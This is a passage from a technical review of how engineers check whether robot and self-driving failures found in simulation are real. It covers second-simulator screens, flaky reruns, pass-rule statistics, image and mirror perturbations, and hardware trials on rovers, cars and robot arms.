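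A search can also find few valid failures even when a high share of its failures are valid. For Dave-2, searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly fewer valid failures than searching in either one alone. Searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators, which averaged 23 per run. An engineer with plenty of computer time might do better by searching in one simulator and screening the failures afterwards.

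A further version of MultiSim also makes it harder to learn what a screen discards. Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict which roads would make the simulators disagree, and skipped those roads. For TCP, this raised the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3. The predicted disagreements lay between the groups of roads on which the car usually failed and those on which it usually succeeded. A small difference between simulators can hide real failures near that boundary. After an ordinary screen, an engineer can try some of the discarded candidates on the hardware, but a search that avoids disagreement never produces many of those candidates.

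It is useful to inspect the cases where simulators disagree. In BeamNG, Dave-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a section of road shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in Donkey. All three systems often changed lanes near the end of a road in BeamNG but not in the other simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that this is due to how each simulator draws the end of the road. If so, those failures depend on a feature that a real road wouldn't have.

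### What has to match

The tests in the driving studies were easier to move to another simulator than most robot tests, because a list of points is enough to rebuild a road. Rebuilding a scene in which a robot arm picks up a mug requires much more information, and an error in any of it can produce a failure or hide one.

**The robot model** includes the mass and shape of every link, the limits of every joint and the strength of every motor. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates the robot for each simulator from one common specification, which also covers friction, gravity and time step length. Lei, Zhou and colleagues match these as closely as possible but accept that the engines will still calculate contact differently. The same value doesn't always produce the same behaviour in each simulator, which is why the best-fitting friction values for the tossed acrylic cube differed.

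**Controller gains** determine how strongly each joint moves towards its target. A common controller calculates the motor torque as

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its speed, k_p the stiffness and k_d the damping. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram mug half a metre from its shoulder joint. The mug adds a torque of about 1.5 newton-metres. If k_p is 100 newton-metres per radian and nothing else compensates for the load, the joint sags by 0.015 radians and the mug by about 7 millimetres. If the second simulator has half that stiffness, the mug sags by 15 millimetres, which could decide whether it clears the edge of a shelf. Units cause larger errors, because a gain per radian is about 57 times the same gain per degree. Lei and colleagues convert all angles to radians and rescale the policy's outputs to each simulator's joint ranges.

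**Sensor settings** include each camera's position, field of view and image size, and the order and timing of the joint readings. Timing can differ even when the images look right. In the experiment with PeVi, the connection to Pro-SiVIC lost about a fifth of the sensor messages. Borg and colleagues ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most common result, which they found removed the effect of the lost messages.

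**Assets** are the objects and furniture in the scene. The second simulator needs the same meshes, weights and surface properties. Even with these, its collision shape for a mug may fill in the handle.

The success check needs the same definition in both simulators. If one requires a mug to come to rest within 3 centimetres of a target and the other allows 5, the result may change because of the thresholds rather than the physics. Using the same code in both prevents this mismatch, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the check itself.

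The software around the policy can handle some of this matching. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that runs a humanoid policy in a second simulation and then on the real robot, using the same observation and control code for both. Errors in that code are then more likely to appear in simulation, before they can damage the robot. But a failure in the second simulation may come from the shared code rather than the policy.

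A run on the real robot can also serve as a reference. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent writes programs to control a robot. After each robot trial, the agent replays the same program in simulation. If the replay doesn't show the relevant behaviour, the agent corrects the simulator and tries again. The results help it choose between possible repairs to its programs. With ten minutes of robot time per task, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 final trials, while the best alternative succeeded in 3. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much correcting the simulator contributed. SimEX screens repairs rather than failures, but a failure screen could also start with a real run, with an engineer first checking that both simulators reproduce it.

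### When the policy fails everywhere

A poor match between simulators can look like strong confirmation of a failure. Kim fine-tuned the GR00T N1.6 policy on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of manipulation tasks in MuJoCo, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of trials. The same policy failed in all 68 of Kim's test scenarios in Isaac Sim, missing the grasp every time, even with normal lighting and ordinary objects.

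Kim writes that the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions were the same in both simulators. But Kim's discussion of the result lists different object meshes, materials, workspace layouts and camera placements. If those differed, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

The cameras may also be mismatched. GR00T takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, while Kim describes a single screen-capture camera in Isaac Sim and doesn't mention a wrist view. Kim's software converts each policy's output into movement using a fixed scale of 2 centimetres. Kim suspects that this scale was wrong for another policy, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenarios. If it was also wrong for GR00T, the gripper could stop short of an object or overshoot it.

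Kim rules out a faulty set-up because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. That shows the robot could physically perform the tasks, but not whether GR00T received the images and movement scale it had learned to use, because a scripted controller doesn't need camera images or learned movements. Six other entries, including GR00T without the extra training, also scored zero.

If an engineer had found failures of this policy in LIBERO and screened them in the Isaac Sim set-up, the policy would probably have failed again on every candidate, and the engineer might have concluded that all the failures were real. But the policy would probably also have failed in scenes that it handled well in LIBERO. Real failures and artifacts would then have passed the screen equally often, so the screen could not have distinguished them.

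Sorokin and colleagues had the same problem with TCP, a driving system. TCP had learned to drive in a different simulator, CARLA, and at first it failed consistently in all three of theirs. Each of those failures would have counted as simulator-agnostic. They retrained TCP on data from all three simulators before they began the search.

As with heavy randomization, the engineer can catch this by rerunning successes, for example 20 scenes that the policy handled in the first simulator. If the policy fails in most of them, the second simulator isn't ready to act as a screen. Replaying the recorded movements from those successes can help locate the fault. If the arm follows a different path before it touches anything, the robot model, the gains or the movement scale are wrong. If the replay works but the policy still fails, the images are a more likely cause.

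### Policies trained in several engines

Even careful matching may not be enough for a policy trained in only one simulator. Lei and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid copy 14 recorded human motions. An attempt succeeded if the robot's body stayed within an average of half a metre of the recorded motion throughout. They trained policies in Isaac Gym (an older NVIDIA simulator), Isaac Sim or Genesis, and tested each policy in all three and in MuJoCo.

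| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The policies did well in the simulator they were trained in and usually failed in others. Policies rarely transferred between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim even though both use PhysX, so the choice of engine can't fully explain the failures. Differences in settings or in how each simulator drives the joints may have mattered as much.

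The average success rate in an unfamiliar simulator was 30%, so even a motion with no special weakness failed about 70% of the time. If artifacts pass a second-simulator check that often, real failures can pass at most 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4, times as often, even if every one of them passes. In the example with 200 candidates, such a check would raise the reproduction rate from 40% to no more than 49%. Lei and colleagues deliberately left out randomized friction and masses in this experiment, and policies trained with that randomization might transfer better. But whole-body motion is sensitive to small errors, and researchers could easily mistake a failure caused by the unfamiliar simulator for confirmation of the original one.

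Training one policy in all three simulators at once raised its success rate in MuJoCo to about 56%. That is 53 percentage points higher than training in Isaac Sim alone, the comparison Lei and colleagues emphasise, but only 6 points higher than training in Isaac Gym alone. For one motion, they also tested randomizing physical parameters within a single simulator. The policies trained that way in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in three simulators succeeded every time. One motion is very little evidence, but it suggests that varying friction and mass in one engine doesn't replace a second engine.

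Lei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any one of them. The argument treats each simulator as a rule that gives the probability of the robot's next state, and the mixture as a weighted average of those rules:

T_mix = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w_nT_n

It then assumes that some such average is closer to the real rule than the best single simulator. This is plausible if the simulators err in different directions, but it fails if they all err in the same direction, as Isaac Sim and Newton did when both transferred far too little momentum in the Newton's cradle test. Averaging an accurate simulator with a bad one can also give a worse result than using the accurate one alone. A screen that uses several simulators depends on a similar assumption.

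Lei and colleagues report that policies trained in several simulators all worked on a real Unitree G1 without further training. They had also randomized parameters for these policies, and they give no success rates or comparison with a policy trained in one simulator. Boeing and Braunl had transferred controllers to a physical robot in 2012. Together, the two studies show that such policies can work on hardware, but not how much the extra simulators helped.

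Evidence about training also supports a screen only indirectly, because it concerns successes, and failing in every engine is easier than succeeding in every engine. The results do suggest which policies are suitable for screening. If a policy has trained in both the search simulator and the second simulator and performs well in both, a failure that recurs is less likely to come from unfamiliarity. The driving studies met this condition because the researchers had trained the networks on images from every simulator they used, including those used to check the results. A policy trained mainly on recordings from a real robot may be unfamiliar with both simulators, and could fail in both for that reason alone.

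An engineer could remove this problem by training a copy of the policy in the second simulator, but the screen would then test a different policy. The extra training might fix the weakness that caused the candidate failure. If it did, the failure would not recur in the second simulator, and the engineer would discard the candidate even though the original policy would still fail on the robot.

Humanoid developers mostly use a second simulator to check that a policy succeeds before they risk the hardware, rather than to reproduce a failure. This is sensible because a policy that falls over in one of two simulators may well fall over in the laboratory. But developers have good reason to keep a policy that fails the check off the robot, so they rarely learn whether the robot would have fallen too.

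## Repeated runs with other images and other random seeds

Rerunning a candidate failure in the original simulator with different random seeds or camera images is much easier than rebuilding it in a second simulator. These reruns show whether the failure depends on one particular seed or image, but they can't detect most faults in the physics engine.

### Two sources of changing outcomes

An outcome can change between runs because the policy draws different random numbers or because the simulator doesn't repeat itself exactly. The difference matters because only the first cause also occurs on the robot.

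*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies one system of each kind. One is a program from the manufacturer Orona that decides which elevator answers each call. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of random solutions by mutation and selection, so it can make different decisions on identical traffic. Its simulator is deterministic, so all the variation comes from the program and would also occur in a real building.

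The other system is the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers using camera images. In the Gazebo simulator, its path varies because of the physics engine, the time the network takes to process each image, and delays in messages between parts of the software. A real rover has processing and message delays too, so only some of this variation is artificial.

To find out why a simulated robot drops a mug in some runs but not others, an engineer can run each of ten policy seeds three times. If the three runs with each seed agree but the seeds differ, the policy's sampling decides the outcome. The share of seeds that fail then estimates how often the real robot would drop the mug, provided the simulation is otherwise accurate. If runs with the same seed disagree, tiny differences in timing or rounding can change the result. The scene is then close to the boundary between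 success and failure, and small differences on the real robot could also change the outcome.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) measured how much the simulator itself contributes to variation between runs. They held a driving system's randomness fixed and ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator. The results varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator in which they tested a different driving system, the results did not vary in any of 200 scenarios.

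The 31% overstates how often a pass became a fail, because Osikowicz and colleagues counted any change in the number of violations. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove consistently, going through a street barrier every time, but CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. In another scenario, slightly different positions at a four-way junction led to a safe crossing in some runs and a deadlock or a collision in others. The researchers suspect several causes, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors, and code that depends on the computer's clock. They recommend at least ten runs per scenario to check for flakiness.

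### How often outcomes change

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) report the widest range of measurements in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call a test *hard flaky* if its pass-or-fail result changes between runs and *soft flaky* if its score, such as the smallest distance to another car, changes. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, Transfuser, which was the slowest, and ran every test ten times. Most set-ups had several requirements (four), such as staying in lane and keeping away from other cars, so the table gives the lowest and highest rates of flakiness across requirements.

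| Simulator and driving system | Scene | Hard flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Traffic | 22–74% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | Traffic | 0–40% |
| CARLA, built-in driver | Traffic | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | Traffic | 0–6% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | Single-lane road, no traffic | 1% |

The scene mattered at least as much as the simulator. BeamNG's built-in driver gave inconsistent lane-keeping results in about two-thirds of the tests with traffic, but in only 1% of those on an empty road. The driving studies that compared simulators mostly used bare roads, so flakiness probably affected them relatively little. Robot-arm tests may be flakier. In the can task that Zhou and colleagues studied, 15 of 37 scenes had mixed results across only three runs.

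Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. Amini and colleagues argue against this. They watched reruns of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the street disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, such as by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Plausible behavior in a simulator doesn't prove that a failure would happen on a road, but these results make flakiness alone a poor reason to call a failure an artifact.

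Discarding failures that don't recur in every run can also remove nearly all failures. When Pylot drove, running each of 1,000 tests once found 19 in which it came too close to another car, and running each test ten times found 66. Of the 1,000 tests, 64 were hard flaky on this requirement, meaning they passed in some runs and failed in others. If those 64 are among the 66, only two tests failed in all ten runs.

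The counts for CARLA's built-in driver fit together less well. Ten runs found 645 failures of the same requirement and single runs found none, although only 66 tests were hard flaky. If 645 tests failed at least once and at most 66 of them ever passed, at least 579 failed every time, and single runs should have found a similar number. The Pylot figures are therefore better evidence of how many failures a single run can miss.

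Running every test ten times takes a lot of computation, so Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's score would vary. The classifiers scored 82% to 96% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A screen could use a similar classifier to choose which candidates to rerun.

### What a pass rule does to a random failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of runs, independently each time. The chance that it occurs in at least k of n reruns is

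P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. For five reruns, this gives:

| Share of runs that fail | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% | 59% |

To validate a failure, Sorokin and colleagues required it to occur in all five of five runs. This rule would reject a failure that occurs in 90% of runs 41% of the time. A mug that falls in 60% of runs is a serious problem, but it would meet the requirement only 8% of the time. Requiring the failure in at least three of five runs would keep almost all failures that occur in 90% of runs and about two-thirds of those that occur in 60%.

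Five runs also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Three failures in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, while 18 in 30 narrow the range to 41–77%. Simulated runs take few resources, so an engineer choosing between two candidates for the last robot trials should usually run more simulations.

Rare failures can still matter in service. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of passing a three-of-five rule, but a robot that puts away 200 mugs a day would drop about four a day. If the failure could injure someone, even a much lower rate could be unacceptable.

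Hardware trials would probably miss such a failure too. Ten robot trials have only an 18% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, so the engineer could easily mistake it for a simulator artifact. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 149 runs, which is easy in simulation but rarely practical on a robot. For rare but dangerous failures, it makes more sense to estimate the rate in simulation and look for the cause than to apply a pass rule.

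However, rejecting a low-rate candidate is sometimes correct. If a policy drops 5% of mugs wherever they stand, a search that tries 1,000 ordinary scenes once each will report about 50 candidates. The useful finding is the 5% drop rate. Testing those 50 scenes individually on the robot would waste time, because the policy is no more likely to drop a mug in them than in the other scenes.

### Making a failure easier to reproduce

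A shorter test can make an intermittent failure more consistent. Valle and colleagues used *delta debugging*, which removes part of a failing test and keeps the shorter version if the failure still occurs. They started the rover further along the track, closer to where it had left the circuit, and removed passengers from the elevators' full-day traffic of between 3,105 and 6,558 people.

One run can't show whether a shortened test still produces a flaky failure, so they ran each shortened test 30 times. Because the same test could fail in different ways, they grouped the failures by type and concentrated on the most common group. They accepted a shorter test if that failure occurred about as often as before, or more often, and had similar characteristics.

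The shortened tests generally reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Tests shortened with the researchers' faster version of the method had a median reproduction rate of 100% on two of the rover's three circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs give random differences more time to build up before the robot reaches the difficult part. Selection may also explain some of the improvement, because the method rejects shorter tests in which the failure becomes much rarer.

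An engineer could shorten the mug test by starting the gripper a few centimetres from the mug instead of across the table. More real failures would then pass a strict rule. But the failure rate in the shortened test doesn't predict the rate in service, because the test doesn't measure how often the robot reaches that position.

### Changing the images

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines, among other questions, how much a changed image matters on a real robot. It compares five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, using a real robot arm and three simulated benchmarks: VLA-Arena, which uses MuJoCo; REALM, which uses Isaac Sim; and SIMPLER. Li and colleagues had earlier found that SIMPLER's policy rankings barely changed when they varied friction and mass.

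The researchers tested four kinds of change: altered images (blur, contrast and lighting), moved objects, reworded instructions, and unfamiliar objects in place of the originals. For each task and kind of change, they ran each policy 20 times in simulation and five times in reality. The study includes 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs in total.

To compare the effects, the researchers calculated a normalized sensitivity for each policy:

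sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate with this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

The best and worst rates are the highest and lowest success rates among the four kinds of change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs with altered images, 74% with reworded instructions, 50% with moved objects and 30% with unfamiliar objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.12, 0.6 and 1. A policy with success rates of 80%, 79.4%, 77% and 75% would have the same sensitivities, although its rates span only 5 percentage points. The measure therefore ranks the kinds of change by relative damage but doesn't give the size of the drop. A change with a sensitivity of 0 may still have done harm, but no more than any of the others.

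| What changed | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Instructions | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Object positions | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | – |

On the real robot, altered images were the least harmful change for almost every policy. REALM reproduced this, and VLA-Arena came close, but in SIMPLER altered images did more than half as much relative damage as the worst change. SIMPLER's narrower scale can explain little of this difference. The scale is narrower because SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, the most harmful change on the real robot, but the real-robot value for altered images is 0.008, so close to zero that leaving out unfamiliar objects would hardly change it.

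A search that varies lighting or blur in SIMPLER would therefore probably report many failures that a real robot would avoid. Rerunning them in SIMPLER with different lighting might not remove them, because the new images can cause failures of their own. If altered images rarely change the outcome in REALM, most candidate failures will recur in visual reruns there, whether or not a real robot would fail. A failure that recurs under ten lighting settings would then show that lighting didn't cause it, but provide little evidence that the real robot would fail too.

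A simulator can also match the average effect of altered images and still be wrong about which policies fail. With altered images, VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies had a correlation of 0 with the real ranking, compared with 0.6 for REALM and 0.7 for SIMPLER. SIMPLER best predicted which policies would cope with altered images, although it exaggerated their effect. Five policies are too few for a precise correlation, and each policy's real success rate with altered images comes from only about 45 runs. These figures don't show whether a particular simulated failure would recur on the robot.

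Training the policies on ten demonstrations per task in the REALM simulator brought their sensitivities closer to reality, reducing the average sensitivity error from 0.110 to 0.041. With 20 demonstrations, the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no extra training, which the researchers attribute mainly to overfitting. An engineer who trains a copy of the policy for a screen should therefore keep the extra training light.

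### A mirror as a counterexample

A mirror adds a second image of each object where there is nothing to grasp, while blur and lighting change how the objects themselves look. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a real robot arm in four tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting produce in a basket. Each policy had 40 trials in each of three conditions: no mirror, an upright mirror beside the workspace, and a mirrored tabletop.

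| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| FastWAM | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Both policies stacked the blocks in 80% of trials without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop. Simulated runs with other policies suggest how this can happen. On a mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper without grasping anything and lifted the empty gripper in 96% of episodes, compared with none on the ordinary tabletop.

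A screen could easily reject a real failure that depends on reflections. Many fast renderers draw each object directly onto the image without following light from one surface to another, so a mirror appears as a plain surface unless they handle it specially. Suppose a search in a simulator with accurate reflections finds that the robot reaches for the reflection of a mug in a polished steel counter. In a second simulator without reflections, the robot picks up the mug correctly. The screen then discards the failure, although the real robot would fail.

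An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. They repeated simulated episodes with the same layouts and policy seeds, but replaced the upright mirrors with matte panels of the same shape. These panels approximate what a renderer without reflections would draw. If the panel runs were used to screen the mirror failures, they would rule out every failure that became a success with the panels. Each row of the table covers 120 pairs of episodes.

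| Policy and set-up | Failures with mirrors | Successes with panels instead | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one mirror | 94 | 9 | 10% |
| WALL-OSS, two mirrors | 102 | 25 | 25% |
| Awomo-0.5, one mirror | 101 | 16 | 16% |
| Awomo-0.5, two mirrors | 112 | 42 | 38% |

Some of these changes may be chance, because two to seven episodes in each row went the other way, failing only with panels. The screen would keep most of the mirror failures, but often because the plain panel also caused failures. WALL-OSS succeeded in 67.5% of episodes with nothing added, about 26% with one plain panel and 22% with one mirror. An upright mirror is an obstacle as well as a visual distraction, and the real trials included no plain panel for comparison, so the obstacle may partly explain the fall to 52.5% on the real robot. The mirrored tabletop puts nothing in the robot's way, so the fall to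 27.5% is stronger evidence that reflections cause real failures, although the mirror may also change the friction under the objects.

Changing the image and the physics separately can show which matters. In another simulated test, a T-shaped block was touching a mirror, and VPP2 had to push it away. In two of three arrangements, VPP2 failed all five attempts, and covering the join between the block and its reflection with a matte patch didn't help. When Liu and colleagues let the robot's arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded every time, with or without the patch. The mirror had been blocking the movements VPP2 needed, so if a screen had varied only the images, the failure would have persisted and its cause would have remained unknown.

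An engineer should compare the images from both simulators before using a rerun to discard a candidate failure. If the original failure involved a reflection, a glass door or a hard shadow that is missing from the second simulator's images, a successful rerun is not evidence that the failure was false.

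## Hardware trials of failures found in simulation

No published study appears to have searched for failures in simulation, screened them with other engines and randomized physics, and then tried both the kept and the rejected candidates on a robot. Several teams have tried simulated failures on hardware, but most of the results are reproduction rates without a comparison group, which can't show how much a screen would have helped. A study of a small rover comes closest to a comparison, because it used one simulator as a screen and tried cases that the screen would have rejected.

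### A rover tested on both sides of a screen

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes a search for image noise that makes the camera-steered Leo Rover leave a taped track. The search placed up to ten small circles of noise on 51 stored images, with no driving even in simulation, and favoured patterns that changed the steering a lot while altering few pixels. The researchers then ran each of the 600 resulting patterns twice in the Gazebo simulator, which in effect screened them.

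Sixty patterns were chosen for the physical rover by a fixed rule. Thirty had made the simulated rover leave the track, ten after a short time, ten after an intermediate time and ten after a long time. The other thirty had not, and of these, ten had few altered pixels, ten had an intermediate number and ten had many. Each pattern was run once on the physical rover. The table counts every pattern twice, once for each simulated run.

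| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real rover left the track in 95% of cases where the simulated one did, and in 47% of cases where the simulated one stayed on.

These two rates don't directly give the benefit of the screen, because the researchers took equal numbers from each side and simulated failures were more common than that. In a typical run of the search, 70% of the patterns failed in simulation. Weighting the two rates accordingly gives

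share failing on the robot without a screen = 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 47% = 81%

The screen therefore raises the reproduction rate from about 81% to 95%, but also discards about 18% of the real failures. Without the weighting, that loss would appear to be 33%. The gain is small mostly because the search had already found patterns that usually cause failures on the robot.

The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was a U with tighter turns. Some of the 28 missed failures may therefore be due to the harder track rather than to the simulator's physics or images. Failure also depended on the rover's distance from the centre of the track in simulation, whereas on the real track both front wheels had to cross the line and the line had to be out of the camera's view. Image noise is probably easier to reproduce on a real robot than a contact problem such as a slipping mug.

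### A pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulation with tests on a full-sized self-driving car. In the test scenario, the car, running the open-source driving software Apollo, turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), walking distance before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and hesitation time (1 to 3 seconds). They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at that threshold the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead would be 0.4 metres from the bumper.

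The researchers ran 1,294 tests in a digital twin of the test track, and about 2% (roughly 26) were unsafe. They plotted the results and picked seven tests by eye for the track. In simulation, two of the seven had failed, three had passed but lay close to failing tests in the plots, and two lay in a region where everything had passed. Both failing tests came from the main cluster of failures. The researchers left out another group, in which the pedestrian starts late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it. They did not screen the tests with a second simulator or any other method.

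On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. An operator started the platform by hand at the end of a countdown, so the timing was never exact.

| Test | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
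| Near failing 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Near failing 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Near failing 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. This is good evidence that the simulation results distinguished dangerous crossings from harmless ones, but weak evidence about the reproduction rate. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 31% to 86%, and they were repeats of only two tests. Both tests produced at least one unsafe run, so counting tests instead of runs would give a rate of 100%. Neither figure is much evidence about the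 other two dozen failures.

The same test could also give very different results from run to run. In the first failing test, the closest approach ranged from a collision to more than 6 metres. One of the five unsafe runs was only 6 centimetres inside the limit.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find out what went wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other unsafe run of the same test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going first. At least one of these runs probably failed for a different reason than the simulated car did. The reproduction rate would be lower if a failure had to match in cause as well as outcome to count as reproduced.

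The researchers also simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings that the equipment had actually achieved. They suggest that tests with little variation between simulations are more likely to reproduce on a track. That is plausible, but of these four runs, the one that ended in a collision varied most between simulations, so a screen that discarded variable tests might have removed it.

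The trials took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete around 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run, including setup.

### Printed objects

Contact matters much more in *Geometric Red-Teaming*, by Goel and colleagues, which searches for object shapes that make a robot fail. The method alters a shape by moving some points on its surface and holding others still, while software smoothly bends the rest. Given pictures of the object, a vision-language model can suggest which points to move. The search tests each new shape from many random starting positions in the simulator Isaac Gym, so a shape that causes trouble in only one position won't score well. This is a mild form of screening, although every test runs in the original physics engine.

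For the hardware trials, they 3D-printed four altered objects: two versions of a USB plug, one of a mustard bottle and one of a screwdriver. They give no rule for choosing these four. The bottle and screwdriver came from a set of 22 objects on which they had tested the grasping policy in simulation.

| Printed object | Trials | Success with original shape | Success with altered shape |
|---|---|---|---|
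| USB plug, first shape | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| USB plug, second shape | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

All four shapes clearly made the task harder. For the two plugs, the simulated success rates of 25% and 45% were also close to the rates on the robot. The robot still inserted the second plug in more than half of its trials, so whether that plug counts as a reproduced failure depends on the definition. An engineer who required failure in at least half of the robot trials would have recorded it as a false alarm.

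The most convincing result came from retraining. Goel and colleagues trained the insertion policy on each altered plug in simulation, then tested it on the printed version. Success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. Retraining in simulation would probably not have helped this much if the simulated failures had come from bad contact physics and the real ones from something else.

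But the way Goel and colleagues made the plugs made a match between simulation and hardware more likely. The simulator splits each shape into convex pieces to compute collisions, and the researchers printed the plugs from the same pieces, partly because some of the original shapes had holes or thin surfaces that the printer couldn't handle. The real plugs therefore included any simplification of the shape made in the simulator. An ordinary mug exists before its simulated copy, so if the simplification filled in the handle, that error would exist only in the simulator. The researchers warn against assuming that failures will transfer this well in every task.

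### Attacks on a walking robot and a model car

Some hardware tests show only that one simulated failure can happen on a real robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall over. They attacked a walking policy that had performed well in a difficult underground robotics competition. The attacking network could send the robot awkward speed commands and add errors to its tilt estimate. The researchers limited the tilt error to 3 degrees because the real estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much even on a flat indoor floor. Another version also pushed the robot's feet, but they used it only in simulation because they couldn't reproduce the pushes accurately on hardware.

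With tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack toppled the robot both in simulation and in the laboratory. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both. Together, these results are more informative than a single fall because they suggest that the simulator estimated the limit of the robot's stability about correctly. The researchers also retrained the policy against attacks in simulation, and the real robot then withstood new attacks with errors of up to 5 degrees.

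The paper doesn't report how many times the attack was run on the robot, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The run was also stopped early to keep the robot from being damaged, so the recorded failure is a fall in progress, and a robot that might have caught itself would still count as having fallen. For safety, the trials were kept to flat ground, although in simulation the attack had learned to steer the robot to the edge of a staircase first.

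In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) tested a one-tenth-scale car that uses a depth camera to overtake two other vehicles. Their method samples situations at random, favouring those that are both likely and harmful, rather than searching only for the worst one. They argue that the randomness keeps the search from settling on failures caused by simulator quirks, which may occur only under very specific conditions. This could leave fewer of these failures to screen out, but they didn't measure whether it does. They staged the worst failure the method had predicted on hardware, and the car crashed.

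They also ran 20 hardware trials of each policy in situations drawn at random from the whole range of expected conditions, so these trials did not specifically test predicted failures. The original policy failed in 5 of 20 trials (25%), compared with 4.4% of 1,000 simulated ones. After retraining, it failed in 1 of 20 (5%), compared with 0.6% in simulation. Dawson and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in safety, but the difference between five failures and one could easily be due to chance.

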